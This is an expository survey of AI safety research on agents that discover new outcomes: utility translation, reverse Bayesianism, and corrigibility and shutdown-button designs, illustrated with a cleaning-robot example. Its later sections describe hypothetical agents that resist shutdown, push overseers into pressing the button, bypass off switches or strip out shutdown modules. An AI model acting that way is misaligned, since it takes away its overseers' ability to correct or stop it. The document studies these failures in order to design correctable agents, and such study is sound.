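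Defining utility by the agent's sensor readings can avoid the crisis, because the readings don't depend on the agent's theory of the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the outside world, and the agent might manipulate the signal.

De Blanc instead translates the utility function from the old model to the new one. Both models have a finite number of states, and the agent's possible actions and sensor readings are the same in both. The procedure is:

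1. Choose a mapping that gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state it might correspond to. Choose another mapping in the opposite direction.
2. For each action, translate a new state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate the result back. Measure how far this is from the new model's own prediction. Do the same starting from the old model.
3. Measure how far the two models' predictions of sensor readings differ after translation.
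4. Add up all these differences and adjust the two mappings to make the total as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average utility of its corresponding old states, weighted by the probabilities in the mapping.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places, then discovers that it has five. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A computer search started from ten random pairs of mappings. In the best result, each end of the new corridor mapped to the same end of the old one, and the middle place mapped about equally to the two old inner places. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1 and everywhere else had 0. If the four old places had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the middle place would have been worth about 1.5.

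De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models. The search can also stop at a mapping that isn't the best. A more basic problem remains even when the search works perfectly. Suppose the cleaning robot's old model has three states for the end of a day: cleaned with solvent, cleaned with water, and still dirty. A better model divides the solvent state according to whether the neighbours are well or ill, but the robot's sensors can't detect the difference.

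| New state | Corresponding old state | Translated value | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, neighbours well | Solvent | 9 | 9 |
| Solvent, neighbours ill | Solvent | 9 | −91 |
| Water | Water | 6 | 6 |
| Still dirty | Still dirty | 0 | 0 |

If each day's result depends only on that day's action, this mapping makes the two models' predictions match exactly, so the procedure selects it. The robot's new model includes the fact that solvent can make the neighbours ill, but the robot still values solvent at 9. Better sensors alone wouldn't fix this, because every translated value is an average of old values and so can't fall below 0, the lowest old value.

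An agent can therefore learn that a new state exists without learning its value. The agent designed by Innes and Lascarides would avoid this by learning the value from its rewards, but only if those rewards depend on the neighbours' health.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the designer instead describes the objects that matter, and the agent looks for things in its learned model that fit the description. A broad description might cover a harm that nobody has named. If the designer writes "people should stay healthy" and the robot later learns that there are people next door, they fit the description. This can work even if the designer has never heard of solvent vapour, but the designer must have thought of people's health and the robot must recognise the neighbours as people.

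### Model splintering

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a more general problem, *model splintering*, in which an agent moves from one imperfect model to another and a concept or reward that was clear in the old model becomes ambiguous in the new one. For example, suppose a machine earns a point for each red object it finds, and every red object it has seen is a cube. So far, counting red objects and counting cubes have given the same score. When the machine finds a red egg, the two rules give different scores, and it has to choose between them.

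Armstrong proposes looking for several natural ways to extend the old reward to the new model. If these extensions conflict, the agent should act more cautiously or ask a person. This is an advantage over de Blanc's procedure, which returns one set of values without indicating that another was possible.

For the cleaning robot, "9 for cleaning with solvent" and "9 for cleaning with solvent if nobody falls ill" give the same reward whenever the neighbours are well. If the discovery refines the robot's list, the old value of 9 applies whether the neighbours are healthy or ill, so the robot doesn't notice the ambiguity and has nothing to ask. If the discovery expands the list, the old reward doesn't cover the new case, and the robot can notice that the two versions give it different values.

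Defining which extensions are natural is also hard. For any new case, one can invent a reward function that agrees with all the old cases but gives a strange answer to the new one. An agent that considered all such functions would have to ask about every new case. Armstrong's definition excludes them by requiring simplicity, but does not specify exactly how to measure simplicity. A similar problem arises with methods that infer goals from too few features, because different rewards can fit the same evidence.

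### Pointing to what people value

John Wentworth's *pointers problem*, also from 2020, is how to direct a machine towards what people care about when they can describe it only in terms of their own models of the world. People care about things such as friends, trees and health, which are variables in those models. A machine might predict the world better than they do without having any variable that corresponds to these things.

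Suppose someone wants an AI system to cure depression, but the system models depression as a network of linked symptoms, with no single variable for it. The system could adopt the person's cruder model, but would then lose the benefit of its better one. It could also aim to make the person believe the depression has gone, which is not what they wanted.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept is certain to be translatable. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for the whole statistical connection between the observations. The first agent's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the second's if and only if the first agent's variable can be worked out from either observation alone.

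This is sufficient because the second agent's variable has to contain all the information the two observations share, including anything that both reveal. It is also necessary because the second agent could use either observation as its variable, and the first agent's variable would then have to be recoverable from that observation.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets the condition because it can be worked out from any large enough part of the gas. A coin's bias explains why two single tosses are related, but it doesn't meet the condition because one toss isn't enough to work out the bias. A version of the theorem covers variables that meet the conditions approximately.

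In the cleaning robot's building, the amount of vapour might qualify if it is the same in several flats and air samples from any of them reveal it. A robot that predicted those samples as well as a ventilation engineer would then have the engineer's concept of vapour somewhere in its model. One neighbour's illness might show up in only one flat, so the theorem gives no such guarantee for it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that variables meeting their conditions don't always exist. The guarantee also requires the two agents' predictions to agree, so it doesn't cover a robot that makes no predictions about the air next door. Even if the robot has the engineer's concept of vapour, somebody still has to tell it that vapour in the flats is bad.

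## How beliefs should change when a new outcome is discovered, from 2013

Once a robot discovers that solvent vapour can harm the neighbours, it needs a probability for that harm as well as a value. Its old probabilities already add up to one, so the new outcome's probability has to come from the others. Bayes' rule can't do this, because it only moves probability among possibilities that are already on the list. *Reverse Bayesianism*, a 2013 paper by the economists Karni and Vierø, proposed a rule of the same name, which reduces every old probability by the same fraction and so leaves the odds between any two old possibilities unchanged.

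### Building states from actions and outcomes

Savage's theory takes the list of states as given. Karni and Vierø instead construct it from the actions available to the agent and the outcomes it knows about, which they call consequences. A state assigns one outcome to every action. Each of n actions can have any of m outcomes, so there are mⁿ states.

Suppose the robot is choosing between water and solvent, and knows of only two outcomes, "clean" and "dirty". There are then 2² = 4 states: both cleaners work, only solvent works, only water works, or neither works. Adding the outcome "people harmed" makes 3² = 9 states. In each of the five new states, at least one action harms people.

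A new action refines the list of states rather than expanding it as a new outcome does. If the robot finds that it could also use steam, each of the original four states splits into one where steam works and one where it doesn't, giving 2³ = 8 states.

In the lattice models of unawareness, someone has to supply the richer set of states, whereas in this theory the longer list of outcomes generates it automatically. The theory applies only after the agent has discovered a new outcome and doesn't explain how the discovery happens.

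### Why the old odds stay the same

Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery, so its choices among bets on the states reveal a single set of probabilities at each stage. They link the two sets with an axiom called *awareness consistency*.

The axiom requires that a discovery not change an agent's preference between two bets that differ only in the states it already considered possible. Let f and g be any two bets on those old states, each extended to the new states so that both pay the same as each other in every new state. The agent must prefer the extended f to the extended g if and only if it preferred f to g before the discovery.

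If π gives the old probabilities and π* the new ones, it follows that

π*(s) / π*(t) = π(s) / π(t)

for any two states s and t that the agent already considered possible. The proof is short. The extended bets pay the same in the new states, so those states cancel out of the comparison, and only the new probabilities of the old states matter. Every comparison has to come out as it did before, which is possible only if these probabilities are the old ones multiplied by a common factor. If the new states receive a total probability of δ, that factor is 1 − δ.

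This update is called reverse Bayesianism because Bayes' rule can undo it. If the agent gave the new states a total probability of δ and later learned that none of them was true, Bayes' rule would divide the remaining probabilities by 1 − δ and restore its original beliefs.

The table shows how this works for the robot if the new states receive 0.2.

| State | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both cleaners work | 0.6 | 0.48 |
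| Only solvent works | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Neither works | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Only water works | 0 | 0 |
| At least one harms people (five states) | not on the list | 0.2 in total |

"Both cleaners work" was twice as likely as "only solvent works", and it still is.

Karni and Vierø use the same rule when an agent learns that a state it had listed but ruled out is possible. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever but didn't believe one could lead to the other. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. Under reverse Bayesianism, the agent gives the reopened states some probability and reduces the probabilities of the others by the same proportion, as it does for new states.

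### The missing number

The theory doesn't determine the 0.2 or the utility of the new outcome, though the old outcomes keep their utilities.

The choice between the cleaners depends on both numbers. If a clean room is worth 10 and a dirty one 0, the robot's old beliefs make water worth 6 and solvent worth 9, as in the designer's original table. Suppose that only solvent can harm people, that it does so with probability δ, and that this outcome is worth −91. Solvent is then worth 9 × (1 − δ) − 91 × δ, or 9 − 100δ. If water is still worth 6, the robot should give up solvent when δ is above 0.03 and keep using it when δ is below that. Reverse Bayesianism allows δ to be on either side of 0.03.

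Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a similar gap, since it doesn't determine the probabilities an agent starts with. This is a fair defence of a theory of rational choice, but it is less help to a designer, who can often estimate the probabilities of familiar outcomes from records but may have almost no evidence about a newly discovered one.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, fill in more of the new beliefs. They assume that on discovering an outcome, the agent also learns how likely each action is to cause it. They add an assumption of *act independence*, under which the result of one action is statistically independent of what the others would have done. If water harms people with probability α and solvent with probability β, then:

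- Each old state keeps (1 − α)(1 − β) of its probability.
- The state in which both harm people gets αβ.
- The state in which solvent harms people and water works gets β(1 − α) times the old probability that water works. The other mixed states follow the same pattern.

With α = 0 and β = 0.2, the state "solvent harms people, water works" gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and "solvent harms people, water fails" gets 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Water is still worth 6, and solvent is worth −11. (Strictly, the assumption also requires the old results to be independent, and here they aren't, because solvent works whenever water does. But the calculation only needs harm from one action to be independent of the other action's result.)

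The 0.2 still comes from outside the theory, and the assumption of independence is often false. Chakravarty and colleagues give the example of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, where both risks depend on how common the virus is. Two solvents whose vapours travel through the same vent would also have related risks. In such cases the agent also needs to know how the results are correlated and, if several actions can cause the new outcome, how likely they are to cause it together.

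### Discoveries that rule out old states

The 2013 theory assumes that every state the agent considered possible remains possible. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) drops this assumption because some discoveries also show that an old belief was false.

In one example, an injured athlete is deciding whether to take a painkiller. The athlete is sure that without the drug they will be ready to compete next year but not next month. They think the drug gives them an even chance of being ready next month, and that otherwise they will be ready next year. They then discover that the drug is highly addictive. Anyone who takes it will need rehabilitation, so they cannot compete next month and may never compete again. Never competing again is a new outcome, and the discovery also eliminates the state in which the drug gets the athlete ready within a month.

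Karni and colleagues therefore weaken the axiom to cover only states the agent considers possible both before and after the discovery. The odds among these states stay the same. In the athlete's case, only one old state is still considered possible, so there are no odds to preserve and the rule has no effect on the new beliefs.

The order of events can matter too. An athlete who adds "never" to the list before realising that competing next month is impossible might take the drug in between. The theory doesn't determine which old states a discovery eliminates. Karni and colleagues leave that to the agent's view of how the world works, and point out that people can disagree about it for decades, as some did over whether genetics had refuted the inheritance of acquired characteristics.

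### Preferences among real actions can still reverse

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, a comment on the original theory, Chambers and Hayashi (2018) proved that discovering a new outcome can reverse an agent's preferences among its actual actions in any way, even if an observer knows exactly how the agent ranks the outcomes.

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) retell their example of a student choosing between two PhD programmes. The student expects to end up at either a research university or a teaching college, then realises that a private-sector job is also possible. Since the theory doesn't determine how likely each programme is to lead to such a job, the student may now prefer either one, whatever they preferred before.

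The cleaning robot's designer would want a reversal, and a theory that forbade reversals would keep the robot using solvent. Reverse Bayesianism permits the switch to water but doesn't recommend it. The axiom constrains only bets that have the same payoff in every new state, so it doesn't cover the choice between water and solvent, because solvent harms people and water doesn't.

Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, replies that the objection applies to the way Karni and Vierø build states out of actions, not to the rule about odds itself. If the states are instead something like the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, an experimenter can offer bets on one old colour against another and see whether the odds have changed. Schipper seems right that the rule can be tested, but this gives the robot no further guidance about which cleaner to use.

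### Cases where the odds should change

Reverse Bayesianism often seems obvious. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who thinks tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and who has considered only thrillers and comedies. Realising that the film could be a drama is no reason to change the odds on the language. Several philosophers defend the rule by arguing that people should keep any belief that a discovery doesn't affect.

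Others have found counterexamples. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, discusses one by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying at Bob's flat and hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, who is a tenant, so "the landlord" and "a tenant" each have a probability of 1/2. Then you realize there might be another tenant. If all the old odds stay the same, "the landlord" must remain as likely as "Bob" and as likely as "a tenant". "Bob" and "a tenant" are then equally likely, which leaves no probability for the other tenant.

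This refutes a version of the rule that covers broad descriptions as well as specific ones. Karni and Vierø's version covers only the most specific possibilities, here the landlord and Bob. Their probabilities could fall to 0.4 each, leaving 0.2 for the other tenant and raising the probability of "a tenant" to 0.6.

Pettigrew has a second counterexample to this narrower version. You know nothing about Jan's politics and give a probability of 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, as you would have if you had known about all four from the start. "Liberal" is now twice as likely as "conservative", although the two were equally likely before.

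One might reply that the two kinds of liberal are subcategories and shouldn't count as much as the main categories. Pettigrew answers that political movements compete to have their positions recognised as main categories, so whether a position is a main category doesn't show how many people hold it. A better reply may be that the example depends on having no evidence. If the original thirds came from a survey of 300 people like Jan, dividing the liberals into two kinds would be no reason to expect more liberals. The robot's odds on whether its cleaners work could come from similar records.

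Steele and Stefánsson's own, more general objection is that growing awareness replaces the whole set of possibilities and can change what the old descriptions mean, so there may be no definite answer about which beliefs a discovery leaves unchanged. In the robot's case, "solvent leaves the room clean" had a probability of 0.9. The discovery lowers this to 0.72 if "clean" tacitly included the neighbours being well, but leaves it at 0.9 if "clean" described only the room.

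Discoveries also tend to come with evidence. The robot might learn about the vapour from a neighbour's complaint. A solvent that evaporates quickly enough to reach the next flat may also dry before it has finished cleaning, so the complaint would be a reason to lower the odds that solvent works. Reverse Bayesianism covers only the change in awareness, so the robot would have to update on the complaint separately, using a model of evaporation it may not have.

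The rule can also cause trouble when an agent doubts its old beliefs. Schipper describes an agent that is 90% confident in one set of odds, 1:1, and 10% confident in another, 2:1, and that always acts on the set it trusts most. When the agent becomes aware of something new, each set can be extended in one or more ways. If the 1:1 set has ten equally credible extensions, with 9% each, and the 2:1 set has only one, with 10%, the agent now acts on 2:1, although every step of its reasoning followed the rule. This depends on the agent acting on a single set, since an agent that averaged over all the sets would keep its old odds. Schipper presents the example partly as a criticism of the rule and partly as a way to generalise it to ideas disruptive enough to make someone reconsider their original beliefs.

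### Experiments with urns

Becker and colleagues tested whether people follow reverse Bayesianism in situations where the right answer is clear. For example, if an urn holds 50 black and 50 white marbles and someone adds red ones, drawing a black marble must still be as likely as drawing a white one, however many red ones there are.

In the first experiment, 344 students watched 20 draws from an urn containing 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. They estimated the probability of each prize, with payments designed to reward honest answers. The experimenters then revealed a second urn and emptied its 15 balls into the first. Each new ball was worth 15 tokens for some students and 375 for others. Some students had heard beforehand that new balls might be added, while the rest had heard only that the urn contained two prizes.

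The students then gave new estimates. Becker and colleagues report that the average estimates for the two original prizes fell by 8 to 14 percentage points, while the average ratio between the two estimates changed by no more than 0.04 in any of the four groups. The departure from the rule was statistically significant in only one group. Among the 100 forewarned students who saw the high prize, 61 shifted their odds in one direction and 29 in the other, though the average shift was tiny.

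In the second experiment, 174 students drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns without knowing which colours to expect. After every draw, they estimated the probability of each colour seen so far and of any other colour. The odds between old colours again did not change significantly when a new one appeared. But the students made another well-known mistake. After a new colour appeared, they gave it and the remaining unseen colours more total probability than they had just given to "any other colour".

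These results are weakened because someone who isn't paying attention also keeps the same odds. In the first task of the second experiment, 40 of 85 students kept their odds constant when a third colour appeared, but 26 of those 40 hadn't changed any of their estimates. Becker and colleagues suspect this happened because a button filled in the previous answers.

*Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes* (Becker, 2023) describes a third experiment, in which 241 people each made 40 draws from three virtual urns whose contents might change partway through. The change was possible after the 30th draw in the first urn, the 20th in the second and the 10th in the third. All participants knew when a change was possible, and about half also knew that a changed urn would have five equally likely colours. Careful participants should abandon their old odds once they suspect a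 change, while inattentive ones would keep them.

*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that people kept the old odds when the new situation contained parts of the old one. When the whole situation might have changed, they eventually adopted completely different beliefs.

These experiments show that people can apply reverse Bayesianism without training and that they don't apply it blindly, but they can't show that it is the right rule. The students who followed it also overestimated the new colours, and nobody takes that as an argument for overestimating them. The rule is correct for the first urn because adding balls doesn't remove any of the old ones, and that would be true however the students had answered.

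Participants in the first experiment also watched the new balls go in, and those in the third knew when the urn might change. A robot would lack this help, so a designer who gives it this rule would need to add a test for when to drop the rule, such as checking whether the old odds still predict how often each cleaner works.

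## Agents that accept correction and shutdown, from 2015

An off switch is attractive when a robot's list of outcomes may be incomplete, because the person pressing it only has to see that something is wrong. But a robot that maximises expected utility will usually calculate that it can achieve more by staying on, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. They study a small version of the problem, in which an agent has a shutdown button, and set five criteria for its utility function:

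1. The agent should want to shut down when the programmers press the button.
2. It should have no incentive to stop them from pressing it.
3. It should have no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It should build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

"Corrigibility" rejects two simple ways to make an agent accept correction, because each leaves out a relevant possibility. One is to penalise the agent for deceiving its programmers. An agent that would gain from misleading them then has an incentive to look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. The other is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. Suppose its goal is to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, and it is unsure how to do so. It will try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work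 better, but will still resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it doesn't consider that inner satisfaction might be the wrong goal.

### Balancing the value of shutdown

Soares and colleagues give the agent one utility function for normal operation, U_N, and another for shutting down, U_S. If the agent values shutdown too little, it will try to stop the programmers from pressing its shutdown button, and if it values shutdown too much, it might do deliberate harm so that they press it.

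*Utility indifference*, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, adds a compensation term to keep the two sides equal. The agent takes an action a, sees whether the programmers press the button, and then takes a final action. Its utility is

- U_N if they don't press the button
- U_S + f(a) if they do

where f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a], and E stands for the expected value. The first part of f pays the agent whatever it would have expected to achieve by carrying on. The second part cancels whatever it expects to get from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same utility either way. Since f doesn't depend on the final action, it doesn't affect how the agent behaves after a press, and the agent shuts down as U_S requires.

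Suppose the cleaning robot must either finish the day's work with solvent or shut down, and that shutting down is worth 0 in itself. The robot thinks solvent is worth 9, so its compensation for shutting down is 9. It then learns about the vapour and lowers the value of solvent to −11. If the designer fixed the compensation at 9, the robot now prefers shutdown by 9 − (−11) = 20, and has a strong incentive to alarm its overseer into pressing the button. If it could switch to water, it would prefer shutdown by only 3. Recomputing the compensation f for the solvent case gives −11, which makes the robot indifferent again. Soares and colleagues warn that a fixed balance can also fail in the other direction, since an agent that wins the lottery would begin to resist shutdown.

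The method works well while the robot is unaware of the vapour. If the overseer hears a complaint and presses the button, the robot stops, even though its model doesn't include the neighbours. The proof doesn't require U_N to be correct or complete, so it covers harms that nobody has named, as long as someone notices them in time.

Defining U_S also requires foresight, because somebody has to specify what counts as a safe shutdown. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping all the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building would require the agent to keep running for days. Similarly, a cleaning robot that freezes beside an open bottle of solvent obeys the shutdown command but leaves the vapour spreading.

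### When the robot ignores a harm it knows about

Soares and colleagues prove that, until it sees whether the shutdown button has been pressed, an agent with this utility function acts as though the button will not be pressed. In their example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent values this plan at 10 because, with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads.

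The cleaning robot can make the same mistake without building anything. Suppose it knows about the vapour and can choose between solvent and water, and that its overseer presses the button whenever the neighbours fall ill. The neighbours are well on every day without a press, so solvent is worth 9 on those days. The robot therefore prefers solvent to water, which is worth 6, because the overseer's presses have removed a known harm from its calculation.

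The method also fails the fourth criterion, because the agent won't give up anything, however small, to make the machines it builds obey the button. Soares and colleagues conclude that they have no solution that meets all five criteria.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the robot a positive reason to leave its switch alone. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it is unsure what that utility is. It is considering an action worth u to the human, and has three choices:

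- It can act without asking, which is worth u.
- It can wait for the human, who either allows the action, for u, or switches the robot off, for 0.
- It can switch itself off, for 0.

The human knows u. If π(u) is the probability that the human allows an action worth u, the robot's gain from waiting is

E[π(u) × u] − max(E[u], 0).

Suppose the robot thinks that using solvent is worth 9 with probability 0.96 and −91 with probability 0.04. Acting at once is worth 8.64 − 3.64 = 5. A rational human allows the action only if it is good, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 8.64. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, the gain from waiting is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action's value, u, could be either above or below zero. The human's decision gives the robot information about u without reducing the value of the action,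 and such information can't make a decision worse on average.

The robot needs beliefs about only one number, the value of the action. It can give solvent a 4% chance of being worth −91 without knowing why. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that five figures determine the robot's best choice, whatever the shape of its beliefs: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, how reliable the human is when it is good, and how reliable the human is when it is bad. None of these requires a list of outcomes. If the human makes the right decision 95% of the time in both cases, waiting is still worth about 8.0 to this robot.

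Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the problem to incomplete contracts in economics, since nobody can write a reward function in advance that gives the right incentives in every state. They also warn against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because this makes it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

### Two ways that waiting fails

The first failure occurs when the robot is certain of an action's value. If it is sure that solvent is worth 9, the value in the designer's table, and expects its overseer to veto good actions by mistake 5% of the time, then waiting is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. Acting immediately is worth 9, so the robot doesn't ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a robot is certain of u, waiting is optimal only when the human is perfectly rational. They think it is sometimes right not to wait, and that a self-driving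 car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the cleaning robot would also act without asking an overseer who knows about the vapour.

A little doubt would prevent this. If the robot assigned a probability of more than about 0.5% to solvent being worth −91, it would wait even for this imperfect overseer. But the game doesn't include that doubt, and a robot that computes u from a table that omits the vapour has none.

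The second failure happens when the human doesn't know about the vapour either. The robot with a 4% doubt waits as it should, but the overseer sees a value of 9 in the same table and approves an action that is really worth −11. If the robot thinks the overseer is right 95% of the time, Bayes' rule then reduces its doubt from 4% to about 0.2%, which is too low to make it wait. If it keeps this belief, it will use solvent the next day without asking, and an overseer who hears about the vapour that evening will be too late to veto it.

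### When the robot's model is wrong

The off-switch game belongs to a family of models called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), in which a robot tries to infer a human's reward function from their behaviour. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programming errors can make such a robot violate the criteria for corrigibility.

In Carey's games, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The robot has the correct reward function 90% of the time. Otherwise, a sign error makes it value the −50 outcome at 54, so nothing it learns from the human can make the safe action look better. Without a working shutdown button, the human loses 50 in 5% of games, an average of 2.5 per game. The most anyone can gain from a game is 2, so the human expects to lose overall.

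Carey then tries several kinds of button:

| Criterion | Design of the robot | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down when told | It decides for itself whether to obey | Every value it considers possible favours carrying on, so it ignores the order |
| Don't prevent shutdown | It always obeys in places where the button works | It takes a route where the button doesn't work |
| Don't cause shutdown | It gets a large reward for shutting down | It shuts down even if its reward function is correct |
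| Keep shutdown working in new agents | It gets compensation for shutting down | It removes the shutdown mechanism if this brings even a tiny gain |

Forced obedience does help if the robot can't avoid the shutdown button. The human can then ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9.

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot has a correct model of what the human might want, so these examples don't refute it. Carey replies that a shutdown button is for cases where other safeguards have failed, and the model may be one of them. The theorem could substitute for a working button only if the robot were uncertain about everything that could matter, and Carey considers reasoning over all possible worlds and values intractable.

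A robot can pass a test for errors even when its model lacks an important distinction. In one proposal, the robot follows orders at first and acts independently only if its model predicts those orders accurately. Carey imagines a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. For the cleaning robot, these could be using solvent with the vent closed and with it open. The human always closes the vent, so the robot correctly predicts "use solvent" every time, passes the test, and then uses solvent with the vent open.

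Carey recommends a small shutdown module with code that engineers can verify. The robot should have no incentive to remove or damage the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the robot's reward function, beliefs and list of actions are wrong. This requires much less than a correct model of everything, but Carey leaves the design as an open problem.

### When the human and the robot know different things

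In the original game, the human knows everything that matters about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each player see only part of the situation. In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the values of running the code are:

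| Operating system | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best choice is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The pair does better, with an average of 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. A perfectly rational assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch, even when it has the same goal as a perfectly rational human.

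Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait if the human already has all the assistant's information, or if the assistant can pass all of it on. But giving the human only a little more information can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If the human can see the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking under the best plan. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the human has less control.

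In all these games, both players know the full, finite list of states and the value of the action in each one. They could disagree about whether the vent is open today, but both already have the concept of vapour. If the list omits a harm, better communication between the players won't reveal it.

### Goals outside the robot's list

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a robot that has to work out which of several goals a human is pursuing. In one example, the human and robot are building a structure from blocks, and the structure needs either two more blocks at the side (goal A) or one at the side and one on top (goal B).

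Placing a block at the side is the only good move for structure A, but it is one of two good moves for structure B. A robot that assumes the human is acting as if alone therefore learns little from this move. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, the move can raise it to at most 2b/(1 + b), which is 0.33 when b is 0.2. The robot still considers B more likely, so it completes B when the human wants A, and the human has no move that could prevent this.

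Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the human chooses moves to inform it. A human who wanted B would put the block on top, so the robot infers A from a block at the side. If every goal has its own signal, signalling has no downside for the human, and both are fully rational, the robot can learn the goal in one step. The pair can then do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. This makes the robot easy to redirect, whatever it believed at first.

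But both players need to start with the same list of goals and the same initial probabilities. If the human wants a third structure that is not on the list, a block at the side can make the robot wrongly certain of A. The robot that assumed the human was acting alone would have kept some doubt. The human may be able to signal that something is missing from the list by making a move that makes no sense under any listed goal, since Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say a robot would typically respond to such moves by choosing not to act.

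### Putting obedience first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, doesn't make the agent's obedience depend on its doubts. The agent has five separate objectives in order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

Each objective has a weight. The task's value has an upper limit, so the weights can be set far enough apart that no gain on the task makes up for a failure to wait. The robot that is sure that solvent is worth 9 still loses 0.45 by waiting for an overseer who makes mistakes. But it scores 1 on the first objective if it waits and −1 if it doesn't. If task values lie between −9 and 9, the weights make this difference worth at least 18 in task value, so the robot waits.

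In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of value from a task can outweigh them. Their model uses Savage's framework, which assumes a complete list of possible states. They also point out that people who must choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different occasions. A robot could mistake this inconsistency for irrationality, which would give it less reason to defer.

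Obedience doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible but harmful on balance, or beneficial without being corrigible. To guarantee a benefit in a single round, Nayebi has to assume that the human switches the agent off whenever its action is worse, on average, than shutting down. An overseer who doesn't know about the vapour doesn't do this. The third objective doesn't help either, because it penalises false statements but not omissions, so a robot that has never heard of vapour can truthfully say that solvent will clean the floor.

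Nayebi extends the result to agents that act over many rounds, create other agents and learn their objectives approximately. The chance of a violation is then at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning. But this bound requires the learned objectives to be nearly right in every possible history, including situations that nobody thought to put in the training data. Nayebi acknowledges that data coverage remains a problem. The problem is large here because an overseer most needs the agent to obey in unforeseen situations.

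### Comparing only futures of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts five of the assumptions for the sake of argument, but points out that natural replies to Thornley deny the sixth, which is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about whether it has interfered. Nayebi's agent violates this assumption because keeping its off switch working is one of its objectives.

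In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes changing which possible histories the agent compares. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes the agent as comparing only histories of the same length, so it has no incentive to lengthen its history by avoiding shutdown.

Suppose the cleaning robot expects its overseer to switch it off at five o'clock. It could delay this until eight by blocking the switch, but it would lose 1 unit of utility by doing so. Among futures that end at five, the robot prefers those in which it hasn't lost that unit, and the same is true of futures that end at eight. It has no preference between a future that ends at five and one that ends at eight, so it has no reason to block the switch.

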